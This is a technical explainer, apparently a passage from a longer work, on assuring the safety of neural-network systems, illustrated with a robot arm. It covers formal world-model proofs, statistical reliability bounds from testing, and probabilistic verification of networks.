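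Like a conventional environment model, the world model can allow for more behaviour than will really occur. For the arm, it might allow a hand to move in any direction at up to two metres per second, so the engineer would not need to explain why workers reach into the cell. The drawback is again false alarms. An arm that must be safe against every movement the model allows may hardly be able to move while anyone is near.

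Dalrymple and colleagues also show how doubt about the model affects the guarantee. Suppose an engineer has proved safety for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system is then safe for all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, this bound is about 90% for 100,000 steps and 37% for a million. The engineer has to estimate ε by observing how well the model fits the world, because the proof doesn't supply it. A guarantee about a physical system therefore always rests partly on the kind of evidence that proof was supposed to replace.

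### Models that nobody has

Critics of the programme consider this gap decisive because, they argue, proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proof ruled out certain faults in the program, but it did not cover failures caused by the parachute, dust or a broken transistor.

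The critics' main example is a machine that synthesises DNA. To prove that it will never produce anything harmful, someone would need a model of what any DNA sequence does to a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need measurements of the body's initial state that nobody can take. The owner would also have to check that the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof. The critics conclude that engineers should aim to estimate failure rates, as they already do for drones and bridges.

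Defenders reply that the critics have chosen an absurdly difficult version of the task. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This can be done without simulating the body, using a list of forbidden sequences and a reliable way to check requests against it. The reply is correct about this example, but the same paper also proposes a system that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. The objection applies fully to that system, because its world model would have to relate molecular structure to disease in general.

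Defenders of formal proof also reply that engineers in every discipline already calculate with imperfect models, and that the accuracy they need depends on who might exploit the errors. A digital model of a memory chip, for example, treats each stored bit as independent, but attackers discovered that repeatedly reading some cells can flip bits in neighbouring ones. The defenders conclude that engineers need formal models of the electronics as well. The example supports the critics just as much, because proofs based on the digital model were correct but did not protect anyone against this attack.

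Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage over an informal argument, though a careful statistical test also has explicit assumptions. They add that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. That may be true, but it does not give an engineer a model of a particular factory within the next few months.

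Both sides accept probabilities of failure, so they are closer than the word "proof" suggests. They differ on whether engineers can justify an upper limit on that probability or only an estimate, which may be too low. For the arm, the answer depends on the part of the system. An engineer can measure the arm's braking distance and add a margin, but nobody has a comparable model of all the ways a hand can look to a camera.

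### The British programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme initially led by Dalrymple at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

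That aim has changed considerably. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced the end of a planned phase of machine-learning research, because Dalrymple expected ordinary frontier models to acquire the necessary skills soon. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for it to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann, who has since taken over as director, now considers a timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems, but first-round projects will run to completion.

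Funding for applications now goes mainly to cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. An American military programme had already shown that verified software could withstand sustained attacks, even on board a helicopter.

ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the growing danger of cyberattacks, not to the critics' objections. Even so, it has moved towards systems whose surroundings engineers can describe most completely. Ammann still hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. The programme ends in late 2027.

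### Proofs written by AI

AI systems now write long and difficult mathematical proofs in a form that a proof assistant can check. For conventional software, this removes much of the work of proving correctness, which Ammann notes has always scaled poorly with the software's size. If an AI writes the proof and a small, trusted program checks it, the engineer does not have to trust the AI. The arm's braking software could benefit directly.

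Neural networks are less suited to this kind of proof. Daggitt (2026) rules out using a proof assistant to verify a system's neural network, because networks are huge and have no meaningful parts that a person or an AI could reason about one at a time. Daggitt also warns that just entering the network may crash the proof assistant.

AI has also helped by writing better verifiers. Wehbe and Bak built Vibecheck in two months with the programming assistant Claude Code. It came second in the 2026 competition, settling only 56 fewer questions than the winner. But no verifier is likely to be fast on every network. One set of competition problems consists of logic puzzles rewritten as networks with a single hidden layer. A verifier that was fast on all networks would also be fast on all such puzzles, and no known method is.

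The engineer also lacks a specification and has to decide what to prove about the arm, whereas a mathematician who asks for a proof already has a conjecture. A proof assistant will accept the AI's proof even if the environment model contains only bare hands. Ammann expects that as proofs become easy to produce, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine with particular care.

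AI can help with that examination too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it could propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two versions give different results. This might well raise the question of whether a gloved hand counts as a hand. The engineer can answer that at a desk, but has to go to the factory to find out which gloves the workers wear and how often the network misses gloved hands.

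## The case for bounds calculated from test results

Once the robot arm is installed on the factory floor, the engineer can test it without knowing anything about its neural network. A machine pushes a dummy hand, gloved or bare, into the arm's reach by day and at night, with each condition occurring as often as the operational profile specifies. Someone records whether the arm stopped in time.

The engineer can calculate a bound from test results without failure probabilities for the parts, access to the network's weights or a formula for what a hand looks like. This matters when a supplier keeps the network secret or when the network is too large for any verifier to check.

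An arm that passes 10 out of 10 tests and an arm that passes 10,000 out of 10,000 both have an estimated pfd of zero, but their confidence bounds differ. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the pfd is 0.26 after 10 passed tests and 0.0003 after 10,000.

### Tests without a failure

If the arm's pfd is p, it passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An arm with a pfd of 0.001 passes 1,000 tests 37% of the time, so a clean run of that length is weak evidence that the pfd is any lower. To obtain a 95% bound, the engineer looks for the pfd at which a clean run would have a probability of only 5%:

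(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A run of n tests without a failure would be even less likely with any larger probability of failure on demand (pfd). For n = 2,995, the bound is 0.001. The bound is approximately 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

An arm with a pfd of 0.001 or more has at most a 5% chance of passing all 2,995 tests, but this does not mean that an arm that has passed has a 95% probability of a pfd below 0.001. Suppose a workshop builds only arms with a pfd of 0.0011. Nearly 4% of them will pass, and the claim that the pfd is below 0.001 will be false for every one of those. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, stress that confidence in this classical sense and the probability that a claim is true have radically different meanings.

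The 5% also applies only to a single attempt. An engineer who retrains the network after a failure has a new system and must start counting from zero, which gives the engineer another chance to pass by luck. If ten versions with a pfd just above 0.001 each take the test, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. An assessor should therefore ask how many versions failed before the one submitted.

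### Tests with some failures

When failures occur, engineers can use the Clopper-Pearson interval, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1934. A 95% interval divides the permitted 5% equally between its two ends. If k of n tests fail, the limits for the pfd are the values that satisfy

P(at most k failures in n tests, if the pfd is the upper limit) = 0.025

P(at least k failures in n tests, if the pfd is the lower limit) = 0.025

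The observed number of failures would be surprisingly low if the pfd were above the interval's upper limit, and surprisingly high if it were below the lower limit. For the robot cell in Pohang, which failed in 2 of 324 operations, the interval runs from about 0.07% to 2.2% if the operations were independent, which corresponds to a success rate between 97.8% and 99.9%.

The lower and upper bounds support different decisions. A factory that requires a success rate of 97% can accept the cell because the lower bound on its reliability is high enough. A factory that requires 99.99% can reject it because the upper bound is too low. If the requirement is 99%, which lies between the bounds, the factory needs a longer test to decide.

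If no test fails, the lower limit for the pfd is zero, so the results can never justify rejecting the arm. An engineer who only wants to know whether the arm is good enough can put the whole 5% at the upper end, as in the zero-failure formula. After 2,995 tests without a failure, this gives an upper limit of 0.001, while the two-sided interval would give 0.0012.

Allowing for failures increases the number of tests needed. A test plan that allows one failure needs 4,742 tests to support a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.001. The engineer has to choose the plan before testing, because adding tests after a failure until the result looks acceptable raises the risk of a false claim above 5%.

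### The targets of IEC 61508

How much testing is enough depends on the reliability target. IEC 61508, the main international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a protective function that is needed no more than once a year, each level is a range of failure probabilities per demand. For functions that are needed more often or continuously, each level is a range of dangerous failure rates per hour. The table lists these ranges and how much failure-free testing would support the weakest value in each at 95% confidence.

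| Level | Failures per demand | Failure-free tests | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free operation of one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 29 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 299 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 342 years |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 2,995 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,420 years |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 29,956 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,200 years |

An emergency shutdown that acts once in several years falls under the per-demand targets, and engineers can test it to SIL 3 or even SIL 4. The robot arm is a much harder case because its protection is needed far more often. If a thousand hands a day enter its reach, an arm with a pfd of 0.001 misses one every day. To meet even the weakest SIL 1 value of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, its pfd would have to be about 2.4 in 10 million, and demonstrating that takes 12.5 million tests without a failure. At one test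 every ten seconds, day and night, the testing would take about four years. In practice the factory would need a second form of protection, such as an arm too slow and too weak to injure anyone.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, but recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

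### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation sets the best-known target of this kind, fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* why such a strict target is reasonable. Even if a critical system met it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

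In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system that fails on one ten-hour flight in a billion. Its mean time to failure is 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. Testers with one copy would wait that long on average to see a single failure, and testers with 10,000 copies would still wait 114 years.

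Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit with a Bayesian argument. In their argument, an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failing should give it a probability of t/(t + s) of surviving another s hours. This probability is one half when s equals t, so a 50% chance of a billion more hours without failure requires a billion hours of testing without failure. A classical 95% bound of one failure in a billion hours requires three times as much testing.

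Repairing each fault found and extrapolating the improvement can also take too long. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. For one of them, the trend implied that 23 faults had to be removed before the program was good enough, and waiting for the last of these to appear would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns in a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Returns diminish because testers soon find the faults that cause frequent failures, while the remaining faults take longer to find and repairing them improves reliability less.

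Systems that rarely have to act but are quick to test are an exception. If the NASA engineers' system received one input a month and a test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would shrink from 1.14 million years to 16 days. Butler and Finelli did not expect this to help much with real-time systems, which usually receive many inputs a second. A program that reads stored medical scans could be tested that fast, but someone has to establish the right answer for every scan.

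*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) argues that the limit in the 1993 argument depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for. Later writers had often cited it as a fixed limit, such as a pfd of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. By 2011, faster computers had made very long simulated tests affordable, but after a billion tests without a recorded failure, other doubts become more important, such as whether the test equipment would have detected one.

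### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually know more about a system than its test results show. The arm's braking software may be short and carefully checked, and earlier cells of the same design may have worked well for years. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with the test results. It starts with a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible value of the pfd, and then updates that distribution using the test results.

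But nobody has beliefs this detailed. Analysts often choose a mathematically convenient prior, which brings in assumptions that no one has justified. These assumptions hardly matter when the data include plenty of failures, but Zhao and colleagues warn that the conclusion depends heavily on them after a test with few or no failures.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. The engineer might state only a prior confidence θ that the pfd is at most some ambitious value ε. Infinitely many prior distributions agree with that statement. The method finds the one that leads to the lowest confidence in the claim that the pfd is at most p, where p is larger than ε. After n failure-free tests, this lowest confidence is

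θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the engineer is 90% confident that the arm's pfd is at most 0.0001, and wants to claim that it is at most 0.001 after 1,000 clean tests. The formula gives a confidence of 0.814 / (0.814 + 0.037), or about 0.957, in that claim.

To see why the worst prior has this form, suppose that 90 of 100 arms are good, with a pfd of at most 0.0001, and that the pfd of each arm can otherwise be chosen freely. Clean tests are least reassuring when good arms fail as often as possible and arms that violate the claim pass as often as possible. This happens when the good arms have a pfd of exactly 0.0001 and the other ten have a pfd barely above 0.001. About 81 of the good arms and 4 of the bad ones then pass all 1,000 tests, so about 96% of the arms that pass satisfy the claim. No other choice of pfds makes this share smaller.

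The number of tests needed is sensitive to θ. With θ = 0.9, 830 failure-free tests are enough for 95% confidence in a pfd of 0.001, compared with 2,995 for the classical bound. The number rises to 3,270 with θ = 0.5 and 5,710 with θ = 0.1. A doubtful engineer therefore needs more tests than one who uses the classical bound and states no prior beliefs, although the two are making different claims.

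No amount of testing supports a claim stricter than ε. If the engineer wanted to claim 0.00005, the pessimist could give all the good arms a pfd of 0.0001, and no arm would satisfy it.

A prior that is pessimistic for one question can be optimistic for another, and Zhao and colleagues consider overlooking this a likely mistake. After 100 clean tests of the arm, the prior described above gives an average pfd of 0.00018. The highest average compatible with the same belief is 0.00049, because ten arms that fail once in a hundred demands raise the average more than ten that barely miss the target.

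### Where prior confidence can come from

The entire improvement over the classical bound comes from θ, so an assessor needs to know how θ was obtained. Zhao and colleagues propose starting with records of similar earlier systems that passed similar checks, and finding what share of them turned out to have no safety faults after long use. The engineer should then lower that figure to allow for doubts about the data. Clean simulated runs and proofs about parts of the system can raise it. For cars, they see the best prospects in simple safety subsystems that contain no learned component and can, for instance, stop the vehicle.

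Developers' past records rarely support a high value of θ. Littlewood and Strigini apply a classic formula to this problem. It says that a developer who has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and has no other grounds for an opinion, should expect to succeed again with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). A θ of 0.9 therefore requires eight earlier successes. For the arm, success means a pfd of at most 0.0001, and showing that one earlier cell achieved this requires almost 30,000 failure-free demands.

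The earlier systems must also resemble the new one, and there is no accepted way to measure how similar two software systems are. The problem is arguably worse for neural networks, since two networks with the same design can behave differently after training on different images.

A certificate does not solve the problem either. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) call it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what reliability one may claim for a system on the basis that its developers followed the practices for a given SIL. Strigini (2025) remarks in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses in support of very low accident probabilities are "so often wrong". An engineer who enters θ = 0.99 should be able to explain why the analysis behind that value is different. The engineer also may not count the same tests twice, first to justify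 θ and then as part of n.

### Miles for autonomous vehicles

The main worked example is about cars. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. A well-known RAND Corporation study used the classical bound and found that an autonomous vehicle would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers.

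Zhao and colleagues calculated how prior knowledge changes the mileage required. They set the goal, ε, at a hundredth of the human fatality rate. A company that is 90% confident before road testing that it has reached this goal needs 69 million miles without a fatality, a quarter of the RAND figure, while a company that is only 10% confident needs 476 million. At the time, Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads.

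This prior belief greatly reduces the amount of testing needed, but it is a strong belief. Before a new car has driven on a public road, few people outside the company would accept a 90% probability that it is a hundred times safer than a human driver.

To support a stricter claim of 4.12 fatal events per billion miles, a company with θ = 0.9 needs about 186 million miles if nobody dies, but 3.88 billion if one person does. The requirement rises so sharply because the death changes which prior is the worst case. With no deaths, the worst prior makes the good cars as dangerous as the company's belief allows. After a death, it makes them as safe as possible, with one fatal event in 10¹⁵ miles, which the study takes as the best that current technology could achieve. Cars that safe would almost never have killed anyone, so the death suggests that this car is not one of them. An ordinary Bayesian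 analysis that starts by treating all fatality rates as equally likely requires 1.15 billion miles after one death.

These distances look impractical mainly because the target is so strict. The same method is practical for vehicles on farms or industrial sites if one failure in 1,000 miles is acceptable. With a θ of 0.9 for a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are enough.

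### Tests that may depend on one another

Every calculation so far assumes that the tests are independent. But a car may make several mistakes in a row when the weather suddenly changes, and a program may keep failing after an error has corrupted its memory. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lets engineers specify how much they doubt that the tests are independent. In its model, the result of one test can make the same result more likely in the next.

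Even a small doubt can reverse the effect of good test results. The table uses the arm example again, with 90% prior confidence in a pfd of 0.0001 and a target of 0.001, and adds a 1% prior probability that successive results tend to repeat.

| Failure-free tests | Confidence if tests are certainly independent | Confidence with 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| 5,000 | 99.9% | 98.1% |
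| 30,000 | over 99.9% | 82% |
| 50,000 | over 99.9% | 38% |

The pessimist can now make a stronger case by assuming an arm with a pfd just above 0.001 whose results always repeat. If this arm passes the first test, it passes all the others. A good arm with independent results and a pfd of 0.0001 would probably have failed at least once in 50,000 tests. A longer run without failures therefore more strongly suggests the arm whose unreliability testing cannot expose.

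An engineer who expects about five failures and sees none might reasonably suspect that the dummy hand is too easy to detect or that the recording equipment misses failures. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, 100,000 clean tests support a 99% bound of 0.000047 if the tests are known to be independent. With a 0.35% prior probability that results tend to repeat, the bound rises to 0.1, about 2,100 times as high.

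Confidence does not collapse in this way if the system might have no faults, because a faultless system would also pass every test. An engineer can sometimes argue that a simple reactor protection system might be faultless, but can hardly argue this for a neural network. A few failures can also help, because a test series with both failures and successes rules out the case in which every test gives the same result. Further successes can then raise confidence towards certainty.

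The engineer can also reduce the doubt directly, for example by drawing the conditions separately for each test, restarting the software between tests, and deliberately causing a few failures to check that the equipment records them.

### Ranges of reliability for language models

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of priors and reports the range of conclusions they produce. A simple version of this approach treats prior knowledge as imaginary earlier results. Suppose a model solves 7 tasks out of 10, and the analyst considers adding one to three imaginary successes and one to three imaginary failures. The estimated success rate then ranges from 57% to 71%. If the model solves 700 out of 1,000, the estimate ranges only from 69.8% to 70.0%, so the choice of prior hardly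 matters.

The full method sorts tasks into domains, such as coding, and into narrower kinds within each domain. Results for one kind of coding task influence the estimate for another, which helps when one kind has few tests. The operational profile determines how much each kind counts towards the overall reliability.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with a true overall success rate of 0.586. From 1,900 results and the correct profile, it gave a range of 0.545 to 0.610. An ordinary Bayesian analysis with one neutral prior gave 0.549 to 0.606, so allowing for doubt about the prior widened the range only slightly. The method can also predict runs of successes. Its range implies a probability of 4.8% to 8.4% of solving five tasks in a row.

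This range is less cautious than a conservative Bayesian bound because it covers only priors from one mathematical family, with parameters between limits that the analyst sets, and the program tries only a sample of those priors. The method also assumes that tasks are independent and that each starts in a new session, so it does not apply to agents that carry memory from one task to the next. Many people now use these models this way.

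### When the bound is too wide

A manager who has paid for 100,000 tests without a failure and receives a bound of 0.1 will probably call it useless. The bound is useless for deciding whether to install the arm, and it may well overstate the danger. But the engineer can explain exactly why it is so wide and what would narrow it. Here the cause is a small doubt about whether the tests are independent, and a better test procedure would cost far less than another 100,000 tests. A point estimate from the same data would be zero, which would give the manager no reason to check the procedure.

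Some decisions are better based on an estimate than on a wide bound. If an engineer is choosing between two camera filters whose intervals overlap almost completely, the engineer can sensibly take the one with the better estimate, because little is lost if the choice is wrong.

Caution can also cause deaths. If a new car is safer than human drivers, people die in ordinary traffic while its maker collects another 200 million miles of evidence. A bound does not determine how much risk is acceptable in the meantime. Littlewood and Strigini point out that human surgeons make many mistakes, so a moderately reliable surgical robot could already reduce the risk to patients. A bound of one failure in 1,000 operations might be ample for such a robot, although it would be far too weak for an aircraft. Where the evidence falls short of the target, they suggest in their 2011 article that society could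 openly set a less strict requirement for a system's early years, and treat this as a political decision about risk instead of overstating the technical evidence.

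## Bounds calculated from the neural network itself

An engineer who has the network's weights can use a verifier to prove that the network is correct, or that it fails, on a whole range of inputs at once, rather than testing inputs one by one. If the engineer also knows the probability of each range, the total for the ranges where the network provably fails is a lower bound on its failure probability. Subtracting the total for the provably correct ranges from one gives an upper bound. Both bounds are sound because they rest on proofs rather than sampled tests, so an unusually easy set of tests cannot make them wrong.

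Such a bound is most useful when a proof of no failure is impossible. The two-input network from the manual proof never misses a hand when the hand's brightness x1 is between 0.4 and 0.6 and the floor's brightness x2 is between 0.1 and 0.3. If x1 can rise to 0.8, the network sometimes fails. For example, at x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.3 the score is −0.1, which means "no hand". A conventional verifier reports this counterexample and stops, so the engineer still doesn't know whether such inputs make up half of all demands or one in a billion.

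### Good, bad and undecided boxes

Suppose the arm's network receives only two numbers and every input comes from a real hand, so any score at or below the threshold is a failure. The engineer divides the range of each number into ten parts, which cuts the input space into 100 boxes. In this example, the boxes are equally likely under the operational profile.

For each box, the verifier uses interval arithmetic or a tighter relaxation to calculate a range that is certain to contain the network's score for every input in the box. If the whole range lies above the threshold, the network detects every hand in the box, and the box is good. If the whole range lies at or below the threshold, the network misses every hand, and the box is bad. Otherwise the box stays undecided, either because it contains both detected and missed hands or because the relaxation is too loose.

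If 90 boxes turn out good, 2 bad and 8 undecided, the failure probability is at least 0.02, because every input in the bad boxes fails, and at most 0.10, because every input in the undecided boxes might fail too.

The verifier then cuts each undecided box into four by halving both sides. This gives 32 smaller boxes, each with a probability of 0.0025. If 22 of them are good, 4 bad and 6 undecided, the lower limit rises to 0.02 + 4 × 0.0025 = 0.03, and the upper limit falls to 0.03 + 6 × 0.0025 = 0.045.

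| | Probability of good boxes | Probability of bad boxes | Probability of undecided boxes | Bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Second round | 0.955 | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.03 to 0.045 |

The gap between the limits equals the total probability of the undecided boxes. Further rounds can only narrow it, so the engineer can stop as soon as the limits are tight enough to accept or reject the network. After the second round, a factory that tolerates a failure probability of up to 0.05 can accept this network, and one that tolerates at most 0.025 can reject it.

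*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) turned this procedure into a fast program. The program starts with the trivial limits 0 and 1 and one box that contains all inputs. In each round, it takes the undecided boxes with the highest probability, since settling those would narrow the bound most, and calculates their score ranges with a linear relaxation. When it has to split a box, it quickly estimates which input to cut for the greatest improvement. If an input has no upper limit, it cuts at increasingly large values until the remainder has negligible probability.

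Boetius and colleagues prove that the bounds are sound in every round. They also prove that the bounds converge to the true probability if the score almost never lies exactly on the threshold and the program splits boxes by a suitable rule. The convergence proof does not cover the splitting rule that worked best in their experiments, but the bounds are still sound under that rule. The program does not yet account for rounding errors when it adds up probabilities.

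The input distribution must let a computer calculate the probability of a box exactly. The inputs may be independent, or they may form a Bayesian network, in which the probabilities of some inputs depend on the values of others. In the arm example, such a network could make gloves more common at night.

### Counting violations

A related line of research counts the inputs on which a network fails. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) rounds the inputs, for example to two decimal places, so that they can be counted. It defines the violation rate as the fraction of inputs in the range that violate the property. This rate equals the failure probability if every input is equally likely.

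The exact method uses a conventional verifier to check whether any input in a region violates the property and whether any input satisfies it. The whole region counts as safe if no input violates the property, and as unsafe if none satisfies it. Otherwise, the method halves the region and checks each half in the same way. In an example with two input variables between 0 and 1, each with 101 possible values, 8,951 of the 10,201 possible inputs violate the property, a rate of 87.7%.

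Counting violations is harder than finding one. Finding one is NP-complete, which means roughly that the search may take very long but anyone can check a proposed answer quickly, here by running the network once. A count has no such quick check, because running the network on 8,951 inputs can confirm only that at least that many fail, not that no others do. Marzari and colleagues prove that the counting problem is #P-complete by rewriting logic puzzles as networks with exactly one violation for each solution. A fast method for counting violations would therefore also count the solutions of every such puzzle, and no fast method is known even for finding one solution.

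Exact counting is slow even for small networks. With two inputs and two layers of 32 neurons, it took between three and four hours. With five or ten inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours.

Marzari and colleagues therefore also offer an approximate method, CountingProVe. It repeatedly cuts the input range in two and tosses a coin to decide which part to keep, until the remaining part is small enough to count the violations in it exactly. It then doubles that count once for each toss. Each violation has a 1 in 2ˢ chance of remaining after s tosses, so the scaled result equals the true violation rate on average.

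An average is not a limit, so the program makes a correction. It reduces each result by about 1.4%, repeats the whole process 350 times and reports the lowest result as its lower limit. A single reduced result can exceed the true rate with a probability of up to 98.6%, which is hardly reassuring, but the probability that all 350 do so is at most 0.986³⁵⁰, or about 0.8%. Counting the inputs that satisfy the property in the same way gives an upper limit. (Marzari and colleagues state a confidence of at least 99% for the interval as a whole, but two limits that may each be wrong in 0.8% of cases guarantee only about 98.4%.)

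One property for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks is that "clear of conflict" must not have the highest of the five output scores when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. For one of these networks, CountingProVe took four hours to place the property's violation rate between 2.35% and 5.22%.

CountingProVe does not test the network on random demands, but it does use the random coin tosses, so its limits are confidence bounds. Marzari's *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems* presents two later methods with probabilistic guarantees, ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe, which identify the regions as well as measure their size. Finding the exact set of violating inputs is also too hard in general, as *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) notes.

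| Method | Result | Type of guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Exact counting | Violation rate | Exact, if the underlying verifier is sound and complete |
| Branch and bound for probabilities | Lower and upper limit | Sound |
| CountingProVe | Lower and upper limit | Each limit holds with at least 99% confidence |
| ε-ProVe | Upper limit | Holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9% |

### Sound limits within an hour

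Boetius and colleagues ran their program on three ACAS Xu networks and the same property, using a desktop computer without a graphics processor. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons. The exact rates and their running times come from ProVe_SLR, a faster exact counter that ran on more powerful hardware.

| Network | Limits after 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact rate | Time for exact rate |
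|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| 4,9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| 5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

The sound method produced a tighter upper limit in less time than ε-ProVe in 13 of the 36 cases compared, even though ε-ProVe gives only a confidence bound, which is a weaker guarantee. For network 4,3, ε-ProVe needed 65 seconds to reach an upper limit of 3.61% with 99.9% confidence, while the sound limit was already lower after 10 seconds. For network 4,9, ε-ProVe did better, reaching 0.73% after 20 seconds.

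These percentages treat every input in the property's range as equally likely, but real aircraft meet some combinations of speed, distance and angle more often than others, so the percentages are not failure rates in flight. A more realistic distribution would change the boxes' weights but not their verdicts. In the example of the arm, if new lamps doubled the probability of every bad and undecided box, the lower and upper bounds would rise from 0.03 and 0.045 to 0.06 and 0.09. The calculation cannot determine which weights are right for the factory.

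### The whole distribution of the output

Some engineers need to know the probability that a network's output falls below each of several thresholds. If a network estimates the distance to a hand, for instance, they may want to know how often the estimate is below 10 centimetres, below 20, and so on. In *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025) calculate upper and lower bounds on the probability that the output is at most y, for every value of y.

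These methods rely on the linear pieces that make up a network whose neurons replace negative sums with zero. In the small network, the score is 1.6 − x1 − 3·x2 wherever both neurons are active. In the rectangle where x1 runs from 0.4 to 0.8 and x2 from 0.1 to 0.3, the inputs with a score of zero or less form a triangle with corners at (0.7, 0.3), (0.8, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.267), which covers 1/48 of the rectangle. If all inputs in the rectangle are equally likely, the network misses exactly 1/48 of the hands, or about 2.1%.

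Kofnov and colleagues do the same with many pieces in more dimensions and with non-uniform input distributions. For networks that contain curved functions instead of bends, the method encloses each curve between two lines made of straight segments. This produces two networks with linear pieces, one whose output is never below the original's and one whose output is never above it. The distributions of their outputs bound the distribution of the original's output, and using more segments tightens the bounds.

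The experiments used small networks, such as one with layers of 32, 16 and 8 neurons that makes predictions about diabetes patients. Only one to three inputs were random in each experiment. The average difference between the upper and lower limits on the probability was 0.013 for the diabetes network and ranged from 0.0001 to 0.076 in the other experiments.

Kofnov and colleagues also estimated these probabilities from 100 million random inputs. For the diabetes network, about 7 of 20 estimates fell outside the guaranteed limits, many of them only because the limits were extremely close together at that point. With this many samples, the typical error of an estimate is at most 0.00005, far less than the average distance between the limits. For a network this small and quick to run, sampling therefore gives a more precise answer, though without the certainty of the calculated limits.

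Kofnov and colleagues report no running times for their main experiments, but the method clearly needs much more computation as networks grow. The number of linear pieces can grow as fast as the width of the widest layer raised to the power of the number of inputs times the number of layers. For ACAS Xu this would be 50³⁰, although the actual number of pieces may be much smaller. The authors name larger networks as a goal for future work.

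### Why more inputs cost so much

Branch and bound avoids listing all the linear pieces, but it has a similar problem with the number of inputs. The boxes that stay undecided are those along the boundary between good and bad inputs. With two inputs, this boundary is a line. If the verifier halves the sides of all boxes, about twice as many boxes lie along the line, each with a quarter of the area, so the gap halves for about twice the work. With five inputs, halving the gap takes about 16 times the work, and with eight inputs 128 times. (The gap in the worked example shrank faster because some of the boxes had been undecided only on account of a loose relaxation.)

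The ACAS Xu results fit this rule of thumb fairly well. Under the rule, increasing the running time from one minute to one hour, a factor of 60, should shrink the gap by a factor of 2.8. The gap shrank by a factor of about 2.6 for networks 4,3 and 5,8, but by a factor of more than 7 for network 4,9.

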